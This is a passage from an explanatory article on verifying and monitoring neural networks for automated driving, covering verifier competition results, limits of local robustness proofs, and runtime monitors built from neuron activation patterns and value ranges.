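| TinyImageNet, 1 step | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

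Undecided cases can leave it unclear which network is more robust. For changes of two steps, the standard network was proved robust on 66.0% of images and the wide one on 60.3%. If all the undecided cases were robust, those shares would rise to 72.6% and 74.6%, so either network could be the more robust. The 2,994 undecided cases alone took about 35 days of computing time.

Accuracies like these would be unacceptable in a car, and networks that tolerate larger changes are less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, networks trained to tolerate changes of eight steps classify about 57% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 84% for those trained to tolerate two.

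### Writing down what a pedestrian looks like

More computing power would not solve the specification problem. Although an engineer can define an empty slot with a few numbers, nobody can write "this image contains a pedestrian" as constraints on pixels. Those constraints would have to cover every posture, outfit, distance and lighting condition, so they would amount to a perfect pedestrian detector and make the network unnecessary.

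In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues concede that a formal specification is usually incomplete and may capture only some important aspects of safety. They add that the operational design domain (ODD) often exists only implicitly, as the collected data.

Most work on image networks proves local robustness. The engineer starts from a photograph that a person has labelled "pedestrian" and allows each pixel value to change by a small amount. If the change is small enough, the label surely stays correct, so nobody has to define a pedestrian. A proof then covers every image in this range, far more than testing could.

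Such a proof covers only images whose pixel values are close to those of one photograph. A picture of another pedestrian lies outside the range, and so does a slightly shifted picture of the same pedestrian. Suppose that a white lane marking has the pixel value 230 and the asphalt beside it 60. Moving the image sideways by one pixel changes some values by 170, whereas the proofs in the table cover changes of at most 8.

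The competition includes attempts at more realistic changes. For MetaRoom, a benchmark on indoor robots, researchers computed the range of values each pixel can take as the camera moves or turns by a tiny amount, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A camera on a moving car constantly moves more than this.

In another benchmark, one network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and generates a camera image with a vehicle at roughly that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two networks as one and checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the first network, so it has five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. According to Ladner and colleagues, the two best verifiers settled 20 of the 21 tasks in 2026, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12.

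An image generator makes a driving property easy to state, but the proof applies only to images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces low sun or a dirty lens, the proof does not cover them. A counterexample may also come from an error in the generator, such as drawing the vehicle at the wrong distance, rather than an error in the network. Alternatively, engineers can start the proof at a late layer and use a monitor to check, while the car is driving, that neuron values stay within the range the proof assumes.

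### Where the competition stands

Researchers have held the competition, VNN-COMP, every year since 2020. The organisers run all verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. A verifier gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets zero if it gives no answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scores 100.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN won ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. In 2026 it won again, this time among 13 verifiers. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks:

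| Verifier | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner settled 94% of the tasks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, searches for counterexamples with a standard attack and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The more elaborate search methods therefore matter mainly for finding proofs, which a safety argument requires.

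The benchmarks behind these figures include networks with as few as two inputs, and the benchmark designers choose tasks that suit the time limits and reveal differences between verifiers. The figures therefore don't show that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks in a car. On one benchmark of image classifiers, with 32 by 32 pixel inputs and up to 3.8 million parameters, the winner settled 80% of the tasks. A verifier can also score 100 with a poor absolute result. On the benchmark that Kaulen built from his hard-to-verify classifiers, α,β-CROWN got the full score for settling 38 of 60 tasks.

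The traffic-sign benchmark is closer to driving. It contains three networks that classify German signs in images between 30 by 30 and 64 by 64 pixels. Most of their weights are either +1 or −1, which saves computation. For each network, the designers picked three photographs and five limits, from 1 to 15, on how much each pixel value may change. This gives 45 tasks but at most nine photographs, so solving every task would show little about the thousands of other views of a sign that a car encounters.

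### From classified images to detected boxes

A detector is harder to verify than a classifier because it has to find objects as well as name them. The YOLO benchmark uses a simplified detector with a much smaller main network than the original. It takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels, divides them into a 13 by 13 grid, and outputs five possible boxes for each cell, 845 in total. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the property holds if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence.

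A proof of this property addresses missed objects and wrong classes, but it does not rule out ghost objects, since the detector may output any number of additional boxes. The proof also covers only the network's raw output, not the later step in which the detector's ordinary code deletes overlapping boxes with lower scores.

The size and position of a box need their own bounds. Suppose a verifier proves that each edge of a detected box stays within one pixel of the true edge, and that the true box measures 10 by 20 pixels. In the worst case, the detected box shrinks to 8 by 18 pixels and covers 144 of the 200 pixels, so the ratio of the boxes' shared area to their combined area is never below 72%. For a distant pedestrian only four pixels wide and ten high, the same one-pixel error could reduce this ratio to 40%. Bounds on the edges suit a verifier because they are linear constraints, and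 the bound on the ratio follows from them by arithmetic.

In the toolbox paper, Cheng and colleagues say they want to extend safe limits on image changes to decisions beyond classification, and to make verification scale by splitting a proof into parts that each rely on stated assumptions.

### Errors in the proof itself

Verifiers can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the verifier Agate gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers, and its developer attributes the poor result partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Engineers can catch an invalid counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is more dangerous because it gives them no input to test, and it may go unnoticed if no other verifier finds a violation.

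One benchmark exposes false proofs by including counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual attacks. Every task in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any claimed proof pointed to a bug. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require verifiers to produce proofs of the properties they claim hold, so that a separate program can check those proofs.

Rounding is a further source of error. Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, while the computer in a car rounds at every step and may do the calculations in a different order from the laboratory computer. In the front-car example, a verifier might prove that the score of slot 9 always stays below that of slot 3, but only by a billionth. Rounding in the car could then reverse the order of the two scores. An engineer can guard against this by proving a larger margin or by using a verifier that accounts for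 rounding, as PyRAT's developers claim theirs does for ordinary processors.

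## Recording on-off activation patterns and checking them while driving

An activation-pattern monitor checks each image as it arrives, so unlike a proof, it is not limited to an input range that engineers have specified. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed this kind of monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018). In their example, a network classifies a scooter as a car, but the combination of active neurons is not among those stored for cars, so the monitor warns that the training data does not support the decision.

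The warning can make the car rely more on its other sensors for that object. If warnings become frequent, the development team can also take them as a sign that road conditions no longer match the training data.

### Building the monitor

Engineers build the monitor after training and leave the network unchanged:

1. They choose a ReLU layer close to the output.
2. They run the training images through the finished network again and set aside those that it misclassifies.
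3. For each remaining image, they write 1 for every neuron in the layer with an output above zero and 0 for every other neuron. This string is the image's activation pattern, and they add it to the set for the image's class.
4. They enlarge each set by all patterns within a chosen Hamming distance γ of a stored one. The Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two patterns differ. The enlarged set is the comfort zone of the class.
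5. During the drive, the network classifies a new image, and the monitor looks up its pattern in the comfort zone of the predicted class. If the pattern isn't there, the monitor raises a warning.

The last step has to use the predicted class because the true class isn't available while driving. A pattern that is common among trucks therefore still triggers a warning if the network predicts "car" and no similar pattern was recorded for cars.

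Without step 4, the monitor would accept only exact repetitions of stored patterns. Cheng and colleagues enlarge a set by letting one position at a time take either value. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the only stored pattern is 001. Changing the first position adds 101, changing the second adds 011, and changing the third adds 000, so the comfort zone for γ = 1 is {001, 101, 011, 000}. Repeating the procedure for γ = 2 adds 111, 100 and 010. Only 110, which differs from 001 in all three positions, remains outside, so the monitor would hardly ever raise a warning.

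In a wider layer, the stored patterns and their neighbours cover a much smaller share of the possible patterns. With 40 neurons, a pattern has 40 neighbours at distance one and 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 at distance two, so for γ = 2 it grows into 821 patterns, including itself. Even if the neighbourhoods of 6,000 stored patterns didn't overlap, they would cover only 4.9 million patterns, less than one in 200,000 of the 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible.

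The Hamming distance counts all changes equally. A neuron whose output drops from 0.01 to zero adds as much to the distance as one that drops from 50 to zero, although the second change probably matters much more to the network's decision.

### Storing the patterns as a graph

A list of millions of patterns would be slow to search, so Cheng and colleagues store each comfort zone as a binary decision diagram (BDD). This is a graph of yes-or-no questions about single neurons. For the set {001, 101, 011, 000}, it works like this:

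- Is neuron 1 on? Either answer leads to a question about neuron 2.
- If neurons 1 and 2 are both off, the pattern is in the set, whatever neuron 3 does.
- If both are on, the pattern is not in the set.
- If exactly one of them is on, the answer depends on neuron 3. The pattern is in the set if neuron 3 is on.

Two routes lead to the same check of neuron 3, so the graph needs to store that check only once. This sharing makes a BDD compact. A lookup checks each monitored neuron at most once, so 40 neurons need at most 40 checks. Enlarging the comfort zone doesn't change this limit.

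Building the graph can be much harder than searching it. Its size depends on the order of the questions, and Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial that finding the best order is NP-complete. They suggest reordering the questions with heuristics before the monitor goes into a car. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025), which stores a system's past inputs in BDDs, notes that BDD operations can take exponential time in the number of variables, although modern libraries are much faster in practice.

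The 2018 paper puts the practical limit at around 200 variables, which is too few for many layers. If a layer is too wide, the engineer can monitor only the neurons that matter most to the decision. For a neuron n_i and the score n_c of class *c*, Cheng and colleagues compute the gradient

| ∂n_c / ∂n_i |

and keep the neurons for which it is large. In the layer just before the output, the gradient is usually the weight that connects the neuron to the class. A neuron with a weight of 0.9 for "stop sign" would stay, and one with a weight of 0.02 would go.

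Leaving out neurons also enlarges the comfort zone, because the omitted neurons can take any state. If an omitted neuron responds to something that never appeared in a training image of a stop sign, the monitor doesn't register that response. A neuron's weight can also be a poor measure of its importance. A neuron with a weight of 0.1 and outputs of up to 50 can add 5 to the score, whereas one with a weight of 0.9 and outputs of up to 1 can add only 0.9.

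### Choosing γ, and the results on digits and traffic signs

To choose γ, engineers run the monitor on labelled validation images, which should resemble those the car will encounter. They start at γ = 0 and increase it until a warning is likely to coincide with a misclassification. Cheng and colleagues give no numerical rule for when to stop.

They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by monitoring a layer of 40 neurons. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The counts below assume a set of 10,000 images, which is consistent with the published percentages. A false alarm is a warning on a correctly classified image.

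| γ | Warnings | Errors among them | Share of warnings that were errors | Share of all 119 errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 10.7% | 69% | 684 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 21.9% | 37% | 157 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 31.7% | 16% | 41 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that with γ = 2, the monitor gives no warning on 99.4% of the images, and nearly a third of its warnings correspond to real errors. If images were checked at random, only about one in 84 would be an error. But the monitor misses 100 of the 119 errors. Increasing γ from 0 to 2 removes 94% of the false alarms but also 77% of the useful warnings.

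The best γ depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If a camera delivered ten images a second and false alarms occurred independently at these rates, there would be one about every 1.5 seconds for γ = 0 and about every 24 seconds for γ = 2. Both rates would be unacceptable if each warning made the car brake, but even γ = 0 might be tolerable if a warning only made the car rely more on its lidar.

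The second experiment used GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. Here the researchers built a monitor only for the stop sign and kept 25% of the layer's 84 neurons, which is 21. The published percentages are consistent with 240 images:

| γ | Share of images with a warning | Share of warnings that were errors | Warnings (if 240 images) | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 79 | 8 |
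| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 36 | 7 |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 17 | 7 |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 11 | 6 |

At γ = 0, the monitor flags a third of the images, although the network misclassifies only 3.27% of all signs. Requiring an exact match to a training pattern is evidently too strict for new photographs of the same kind of sign. Enlarging the comfort zone works better on the signs than on the digits, since false alarms fall from 71 to 5 and the monitor still catches six of the eight errors it caught before.

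However, this favourable result relies on very few images. Six of the eleven warnings were for misclassified images, so the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 23% to 83%. The number of errors the monitor missed is also unknown, because the 3.27% error rate covers all 43 classes and the rate relevant to the stop-sign monitor could be higher or lower.

In both experiments, the validation images came from the same data set as the training images. The results therefore measure how well the monitor finds misclassified digits and signs, but they don't test its main purpose, which is to react to unfamiliar inputs such as snow or an unknown kind of vehicle. Engineers who choose γ this way should evaluate the final monitor on a separate test set.

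Cheng and colleagues also tried the monitor on the small network that selects the vehicle to follow on a highway. They describe the system but report no figures for it, so the 2018 paper has no measured results from a driving task. They expected the method to apply directly to detectors such as YOLO, but detectors need separate tests.

### What a warning proves

A warning from this monitor proves only that, on the monitored neurons, no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a pattern within Hamming distance γ of the new one. The comfort zone contains every pattern within that distance of a pattern from those training images, so this guarantee holds however rare the situation is and whatever the distribution of images on the road. Cheng and colleagues contrast it with the guarantees of statistical detectors, which hold only with some probability, and argue that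 it makes the monitor easier to certify.

The guarantee assumes that the car runs the same network and gets the same on-off results. If the car's computer rounds differently from the laboratory's, a neuron whose value is very close to zero could change state, and the monitor might warn about one of its own training images. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) presents monitors that allow for small changes and can use more than one bit per neuron.

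The guarantee is also easy to satisfy. A monitor with γ = 0 on a very wide layer might warn about nearly every new image, and each warning would be correct in this sense. But the engineers want to know whether the network's answer is wrong, and a warning doesn't prove that it is. Even with γ = 2, the network classified 41 of the 60 flagged digits correctly.

The absence of a warning also doesn't prove that an answer is right, or even that the image resembles a training image. For example, a layer might have two neurons, where the first neuron's output is the score for "car" and the second's is the score for "pedestrian". Outputs of 3 and 1 make the network answer "car", and outputs of 1 and 3 make it answer "pedestrian", but both have the pattern 11. If training contained both cases, 11 is in the comfort zones of both classes. If a pedestrian in unusual clothing then produces outputs of 3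 and 1, the network answers "car" and the monitor gives no warning.

Such errors occurred with the digits. For γ = 0, the monitor missed 37 of the 119 errors. Each of these 37 misclassified images had exactly the same pattern as a training image of the digit the network wrongly predicted. Increasing γ cannot catch these errors, because their patterns are already in the comfort zone.

### Patterns that determine the network's answer

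Verification can make a familiar activation pattern stronger evidence. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) build one partial pattern for each digit instead of storing a pattern for every image. They include a neuron as "on" if it is on for at least a share δ of the digit's training images, and as "off" if it is off for at least that share. All other neurons can be either on or off. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images match it.

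The table adds up their results for the ten digits of the MNIST test set. The last column counts an image once for every wrong digit whose pattern it matches.

| δ | Images that match their own digit's pattern (of 10,000) | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 1.00, for example, 20 images of other digits matched the pattern for 0. Choosing δ involves a trade-off similar to that of choosing γ, because a pattern loose enough to match almost every image of one digit also matches images of other digits.

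For the digit 1 and δ = 0.99, Geng and colleagues then used the verifier Marabou to prove that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. According to the researchers, proofs that start from a single image and allow small pixel changes would cover none of these test images, because two images of the same digit differ by more than verifiers can handle. They also proved that no input can match the δ = 0.99 patterns of two different digits. At δ = 1.00, however, they could construct inputs that match the patterns of any two digits.

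A match with a verified pattern proves what the network's output will be, which the car already has from running the network. It doesn't prove that the image shows a 1, because the proof covers every input with that pattern. A picture of a lamp post with the same pattern would also be classified as "1". Verified patterns let engineers examine one large region of inputs as a unit instead of a tiny range around each photograph.

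Harder images make such patterns more difficult to find. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, there was no pattern for δ = 1.00. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the smallest pattern that still determines the class, but reports that formally verifying its estimated patterns is still impractical with current verifiers.

The 2018 monitor learns only from training images that the network classified correctly. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) also learns from the misclassified ones. It trains a decision tree to predict, from the neurons in one layer, whether the network's answer is correct. Each path through the tree becomes a rule, such as "if neurons 3 and 29 are on and neuron 12 is off, the answer is correct". At runtime, the tool labels each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain".

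The researchers' digit examples show how much the rules vary:

| Rule for | Based on | Precision on test images | Share of relevant test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer "2" | on-off states | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| Correct answer "5" | neuron values | 100% | 78.2% |
| Wrong answer | neuron values | 80% | 30% |

Precision is the share of matching images for which the rule is right. All three rules had 100% precision on the training images, so the drop for the first and third shows how much a tree can overfit its training data. Rules can also differ in how easy they are to verify. Marabou proved the rule for "5" in 15 seconds, for pixel and neuron values within the ranges seen in the matching training images. For "2", it ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the other three.

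*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment (A Comparative and Replicability Study)* (2024) compared Prophecy with two other tools that evaluate a network's outputs at runtime. Only Prophecy could handle both images and tabular data without modification.

### Comparing patterns without a BDD

The 2018 monitor is limited to about 200 variables, so it cannot be used directly on the convolutional layers of most image networks. A convolutional layer moves a set of small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of outputs called a channel. In the classifier VGG-16, one such layer has 512 channels of 28 by 28 values, or 401,408 neurons.

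Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, developed a monitor for layers of this size and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. They shorten each pattern and compare it with the stored ones directly:

1. For each channel, keep only the highest value. This reduces the 401,408 values to 512.
2. Set a threshold at the *p*-th percentile of the values, and write 1 for channels above it and 0 for the rest. With *p* = 90, about 51 of the 512 channels are on.
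3. Combine the new pattern with every stored pattern by the operation XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. Counting the ones gives the Hamming distance.
4. Classify the image as out-of-distribution (OOD) if the distance to the nearest stored pattern is greater than a threshold τ.

A graphics processor can carry out step 3 for many patterns in parallel, and 50,000 patterns of 512 bits take up only 3.2 megabytes. The program computes the distance itself, so the set does not need to be enlarged. The threshold is a percentile rather than zero because a filter's highest value is positive if the filter responds anywhere in the image, so a threshold of zero would leave most channels on. The shortened pattern does not record where a feature appears or how often, so a filter that responds to wheels might give the same bit for one car as for a row of twenty.

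The method can monitor several layers and take a majority vote across an odd number of them to decide whether the image is OOD. A warning then means that in more than half of the monitored layers, every stored pattern was further from the image's pattern than that layer's τ.

Olber and colleagues point out that training gives a reason to trust on-off patterns. When a ReLU neuron is off for an image, training doesn't adjust the neuron's incoming weights in response to that image. The pattern therefore shows which neurons the image helped to train. This supports giving a warning when a pattern is unfamiliar, but it doesn't show that a familiar pattern is safe.

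They tested the method on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another image classifier, with seven data sets of digits, letters, clothing and small photographs. In each of 308 experiments, they treated the network's training data as familiar and a different data set as OOD. They chose τ and the other settings using a third data set, also OOD, so that the monitor was set up without any examples of the kind it had to detect in the test.

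The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The two comparison methods are Mahalanobis, which measures how far an image's neuron values are from those typical of a class, and ODIN, which adjusts the softmax output and the image to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

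| Training images | VGG-16: patterns | VGG-16: Mahalanobis | VGG-16: ODIN | ResNet-50: patterns | ResNet-50: Mahalanobis | ResNet-50: ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.914 | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.856 |
| MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.925 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.888 | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.834 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.836 | 0.887 | 0.915 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.923 |
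| CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.682 | 0.784 | 0.661 | 0.654 | 0.760 |
| STL10 | 0.952 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.805 | 0.758 | 0.889 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.929 | 0.843 | 0.749 | 0.833 | 0.818 | 0.832 |

On average, the patterns clearly performed best on VGG-16 and matched ODIN on ResNet-50. Their lead on VGG-16 was three percentage points, which the paper reports as 3.4% relative to the rival's score. The ranking also depended on the training images. The patterns were almost perfect for digits, but ODIN did better for both CIFAR sets on both networks.

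The comparison somewhat favours the new method because Olber and colleagues tried 16 configurations for each network and entered the best ones, while the rival methods ran with the settings from their original software. On VGG-16, the best configuration reached 83.3% accuracy (the share of images correctly sorted into familiar and OOD), compared with 82.3% for Mahalanobis. But only two of the 16 configurations beat Mahalanobis on that network, and seven of 16 did on ResNet-50.

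Choosing the settings is the main difficulty in practice. In supplementary experiments on a network trained on images of clothing, Olber and colleagues found no layer or percentile *p* that was best in every case. In one layer, *p* = 30 gave an accuracy of 83% when the OOD images were digits and 67% when they were random noise, while *p* = 90 gave 64% for digits and 79% for noise. A car maker would have to choose *p* without knowing what the unfamiliar images will look like.

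The speed results are more convincing. On a desktop graphics card, the method took 8 milliseconds per image on VGG-16 and 15 on ResNet-50, compared with 217 and 86 for Mahalanobis. A camera that delivers ten images a second leaves 100 milliseconds for each, so a car's computer of about the same speed would have time for the check. However, none of the data sets contains road scenes, and telling clothing from digits is far easier than telling a familiar street from the same street in fog.

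In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the strength of a neuron's response, which an on-off record discards. They observed that a familiar image is more likely than an out-of-distribution image to activate a few neurons in a channel very strongly, and built a score from this difference. The coverage score by Liu and colleagues, which uses how common each neuron's state was in training, beat 21 earlier methods on three image benchmarks. Both methods compute a graded score instead of checking whether a pattern is in a stored set. Engineers can therefore tune them more finely, but a warning no longer proves that a certain kind of pattern was absent from training.

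### Networks without ReLU

In a ReLU network, a neuron that is "off" contributes nothing to the next layer. Many newer networks, including most transformers, use smooth activation functions instead. A common one is GELU, which multiplies the input *x* by the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The output is close to *x* for large positive inputs and close to zero for very negative ones, but moderately negative inputs give outputs further below zero. An input of −3 gives about −0.004, while an input of −0.75 gives about −0.17.

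Both of these neurons would count as off, although the second still affects the result. GELU decreases for inputs below about −0.752, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that about 63% of the inputs it measured in a trained transformer were in that range. The bit 0 therefore covers behaviours that the network treats differently.

On-off patterns may still be informative in such networks. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) examined 500,000 tokens, the pieces into which a transformer divides its input. One neuron was active for 11.3% of them and another for 78.3%. If the two were independent, both would be active for about 44,200 tokens, but both were active for only 18,259. The network had learned this relationship, which the shape of GELU doesn't explain. A monitor that stores whole patterns could detect when an input activates such neurons together.

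Engineers can apply the 2018 method to a smooth activation function by choosing a threshold other than zero, which the general definition in the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues allows. The one-way guarantee still holds because it depends only on the stored bits. But no threshold is as natural as zero is for ReLU, so the threshold becomes another setting to choose from data.

Prophecy learns a separate threshold for each neuron in a rule instead of using a common one. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, using pictures of cars and trucks. They recorded 263,168 values per image from one layer and learned rules from images that CLIP had classified correctly and incorrectly. On test images, the rule for errors had a precision of 36% and found only 8% of the errors. The rule for correct answers had a precision of 67%. These percentages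 fit a test set with 100 correct and 49 incorrect answers. Since 67% of all answers in such a set are correct, a match with the rule for correct answers gave no information about whether CLIP was right.

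## Monitoring the range of neuron values

An on-off pattern is the same whether a neuron outputs 0.5 or 50. A box monitor can distinguish the two because it stores the lowest and highest value each neuron produced on the training data and warns when a new value falls outside that range. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues traces the idea to two papers that appeared independently at around the same time. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) used it to detect images of classes missing from a network's training data. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) used it to check an assumption of a formal proof while the car is driving.

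For a layer of *d* neurons, the monitor is a list of *d* ranges [m_i, M_i] with

m_i = min_x f_i(x) − δ

M_i = max_x f_i(x) + δ

Here *x* runs over the training images, f_i(x) is the value of neuron *i* for image *x*, and δ is a small margin that the engineer can adjust. The monitor warns if any neuron's value is below its m_i or above its M_i. If a neuron's training values are 0.2, 1.5 and 3 and δ is 0.1, the range is [0.1, 3.1]. A value of 50 triggers a warning, but a value of 2.2 doesn't, although no training image produced a value close to 2.2. The ranges of two neurons form a rectangle, and the ranges of more neurons form a box with one dimension per neuron.

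A box stores two numbers per neuron, however many training images there are, and it needs no on-off threshold, so it works for smooth activation functions as well as for ReLU. It is also much easier to build than a binary decision diagram (BDD). Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory, at 8 gigabytes, trying to build a BDD for a layer of 84 neurons. For a layer of 40 neurons in a digit classifier, the BDD took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check 10,000 images. Boxes for four layers took 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to check the images. Grouping the training images beforehand took another 159 seconds, so boxes are faster for checking images but not necessarily faster to build.

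As long as δ isn't negative, no image used to build the box can trigger a warning, but new images of a familiar kind can. If a new image comes from the same source as *n* training images, and no two values are equal, the chance that a given neuron's value falls outside its training range is 2/(n + 1). With 1,000 training images and 84 neurons, an ordinary image therefore falls outside 0.17 ranges on average, and up to 17% of ordinary images would trigger a warning if δ were zero. This fits the experience of Henzinger and colleagues with German traffic signs. They had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, considered that too few, and enlarged every box by 10%.

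### Combinations that never occurred

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that the training images produced only the values (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each neuron's range is [0, 1], so the box is the square with these points at opposite corners, and the monitor also accepts (0, 1). If the first neuron responds to wheels and the second to headlights, every training image showed both or neither. An object with headlights but no wheels would be new, but the monitor would give no warning because each value is within its range.

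An on-off monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would store the patterns 00 and 11 and warn about (0, 1), but it would accept (50, 50), which the box rejects. With more neurons, the box accepts more combinations that are absent from the training data. In a layer of 40 neurons, a box around training data at two opposite corners also accepts all the other corners, about a trillion of them.

Henzinger and colleagues therefore build several boxes per class:

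1. They run the training images through the network and keep the correctly classified ones.
2. For each class, they group the layer's values with k-means, a standard method that places *k* centres so that the points lie close to the nearest one. They increase *k* until another centre improves the fit by less than a chosen share τ.
3. They draw a separate box around each group.
4. During operation, the monitor accepts an image if its values lie in any box of the predicted class.

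*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) shows the effect on five points in a plane, three at the upper left and two at the lower right. A single box around all five is 0.9 wide and 0.8 high, with an area of 0.72. Separate boxes around the two groups have areas of 0.05 and 0.04, so a monitor that uses them accepts an eighth of the area that the single box does.

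In a layer with many neurons, overlapping boxes make the exact volume slow to compute, so Wu and colleagues estimate it. They divide each side of the big box into as many equal parts as there are points and count the cells that the small boxes touch. The example has five points, and the small boxes touch 7 of the 25 cells, or 28%. This "clustering coverage" measures how coarse the monitor is, not coverage of driving conditions.

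Smaller boxes can cause more false warnings. In the example with (0, 0) and (1, 1), two clusters give two boxes that each contain a single point, and with δ = 0 the monitor would reject everything else. The same problem arises with realistic amounts of data. If an engineer splits 1,000 training images into ten clusters of 100, then by the record-breaking calculation an ordinary image breaks on average 1.7 of the 84 ranges of its own cluster's box, and most ordinary images would trigger a warning unless they fell into another box. Clustering therefore needs a lot of training data or a large margin.

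*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes a method that groups training images by their on-off patterns. It first groups images with identical patterns, then merges these groups into 30 clusters by Hamming distance and draws a box around each cluster. The method uses on-off patterns because a ReLU network computes one linear formula as long as no neuron switches on or off, so a box that stays within one pattern corresponds to a simple set of linear limits on the image.

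### How clustered boxes performed

Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor on digits, clothing, small colour photographs and traffic signs. They trained each network on only some of a data set's classes, so images from the remaining classes were novel inputs. They counted a warning on a correctly classified image as a false alarm. Checking an image took less than a millisecond on a laptop. For comparison, they also rejected every image whose softmax value was below 0.9 or 0.99, but this did poorly when the network had been trained on few classes.

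In one variant, they added the test images of the known classes to the boxes. This inevitably eliminated the false alarms, because they then tested the monitor on those same images. The more informative result is that detection of the unknown classes often barely changed. In those cases, the boxes could expand to cover more familiar images without covering many more unfamiliar ones.

They also tried octagons, which exclude some combinations of neuron values that a box allows. On digits, boxes on four layers detected more unknown images than octagons on one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape, because the number of layers also differed. Still, an engineer with limited time would probably do better to monitor more layers before trying a finer shape.

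Wu and colleagues added a second set of boxes, built from training images that the network had misclassified. The monitor accepts an image if its values lie only in a "correct" box, reports "uncertain" if they lie in both a "correct" and an "incorrect" box, and rejects it otherwise. The additional boxes can therefore only change an acceptance to "uncertain".

One experiment used 480 monitors for a digit classifier, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve values of τ. The monitors were tested on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. They gave very few false alarms but missed many unfamiliar images. In most cases, the number of correctly accepted digits began to fall only when τ was below 0.1, so the boxes were far too coarse at most settings. For the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, changing τ made no difference.

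The number of "uncertain" answers usually fell to zero when τ was small. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that correct and incorrect decisions are well separated inside the network, but warn that it may only mean that some boxes have shrunk to a single image. The second explanation is plausible because the network was 99.76% accurate on its 60,000 training images, which leaves about 144 mistakes, or about 14 per digit, from which to build the incorrect boxes.

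The best layer also depended on the dataset. It was the output layer for digits but, in most cases, the fourth layer from the end for clothing. Wu and colleagues know of no rule that would predict which layer is best.

### Two bits for each neuron

A monitor that stores more than one bit per neuron can record both the combination of neuron values and their rough size. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* uses two bits per neuron and three thresholds, c1 < c2 < c3. A value above c3 is coded as 11, one between c2 and c3 as 10, one between c1 and c2 as 01, and one at or below c1 as 00.

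With thresholds of −0.1, 0.5 and 1.1 for both neurons in the small example, the training point (0, 0) becomes 01 01 and (1, 1) becomes 10 10. The new point (0, 1) becomes 01 10, and (50, 50) becomes 11 11. Neither pattern is in the set, so the monitor warns about both points.

Box monitors and on-off monitors are special cases of this scheme. If c2 and c3 are a neuron's lowest and highest training values and c1 is minus infinity, the code 10 means "within the training range". If c1 is minus infinity and c3 is plus infinity, the code reduces to an on-off bit with threshold c2.

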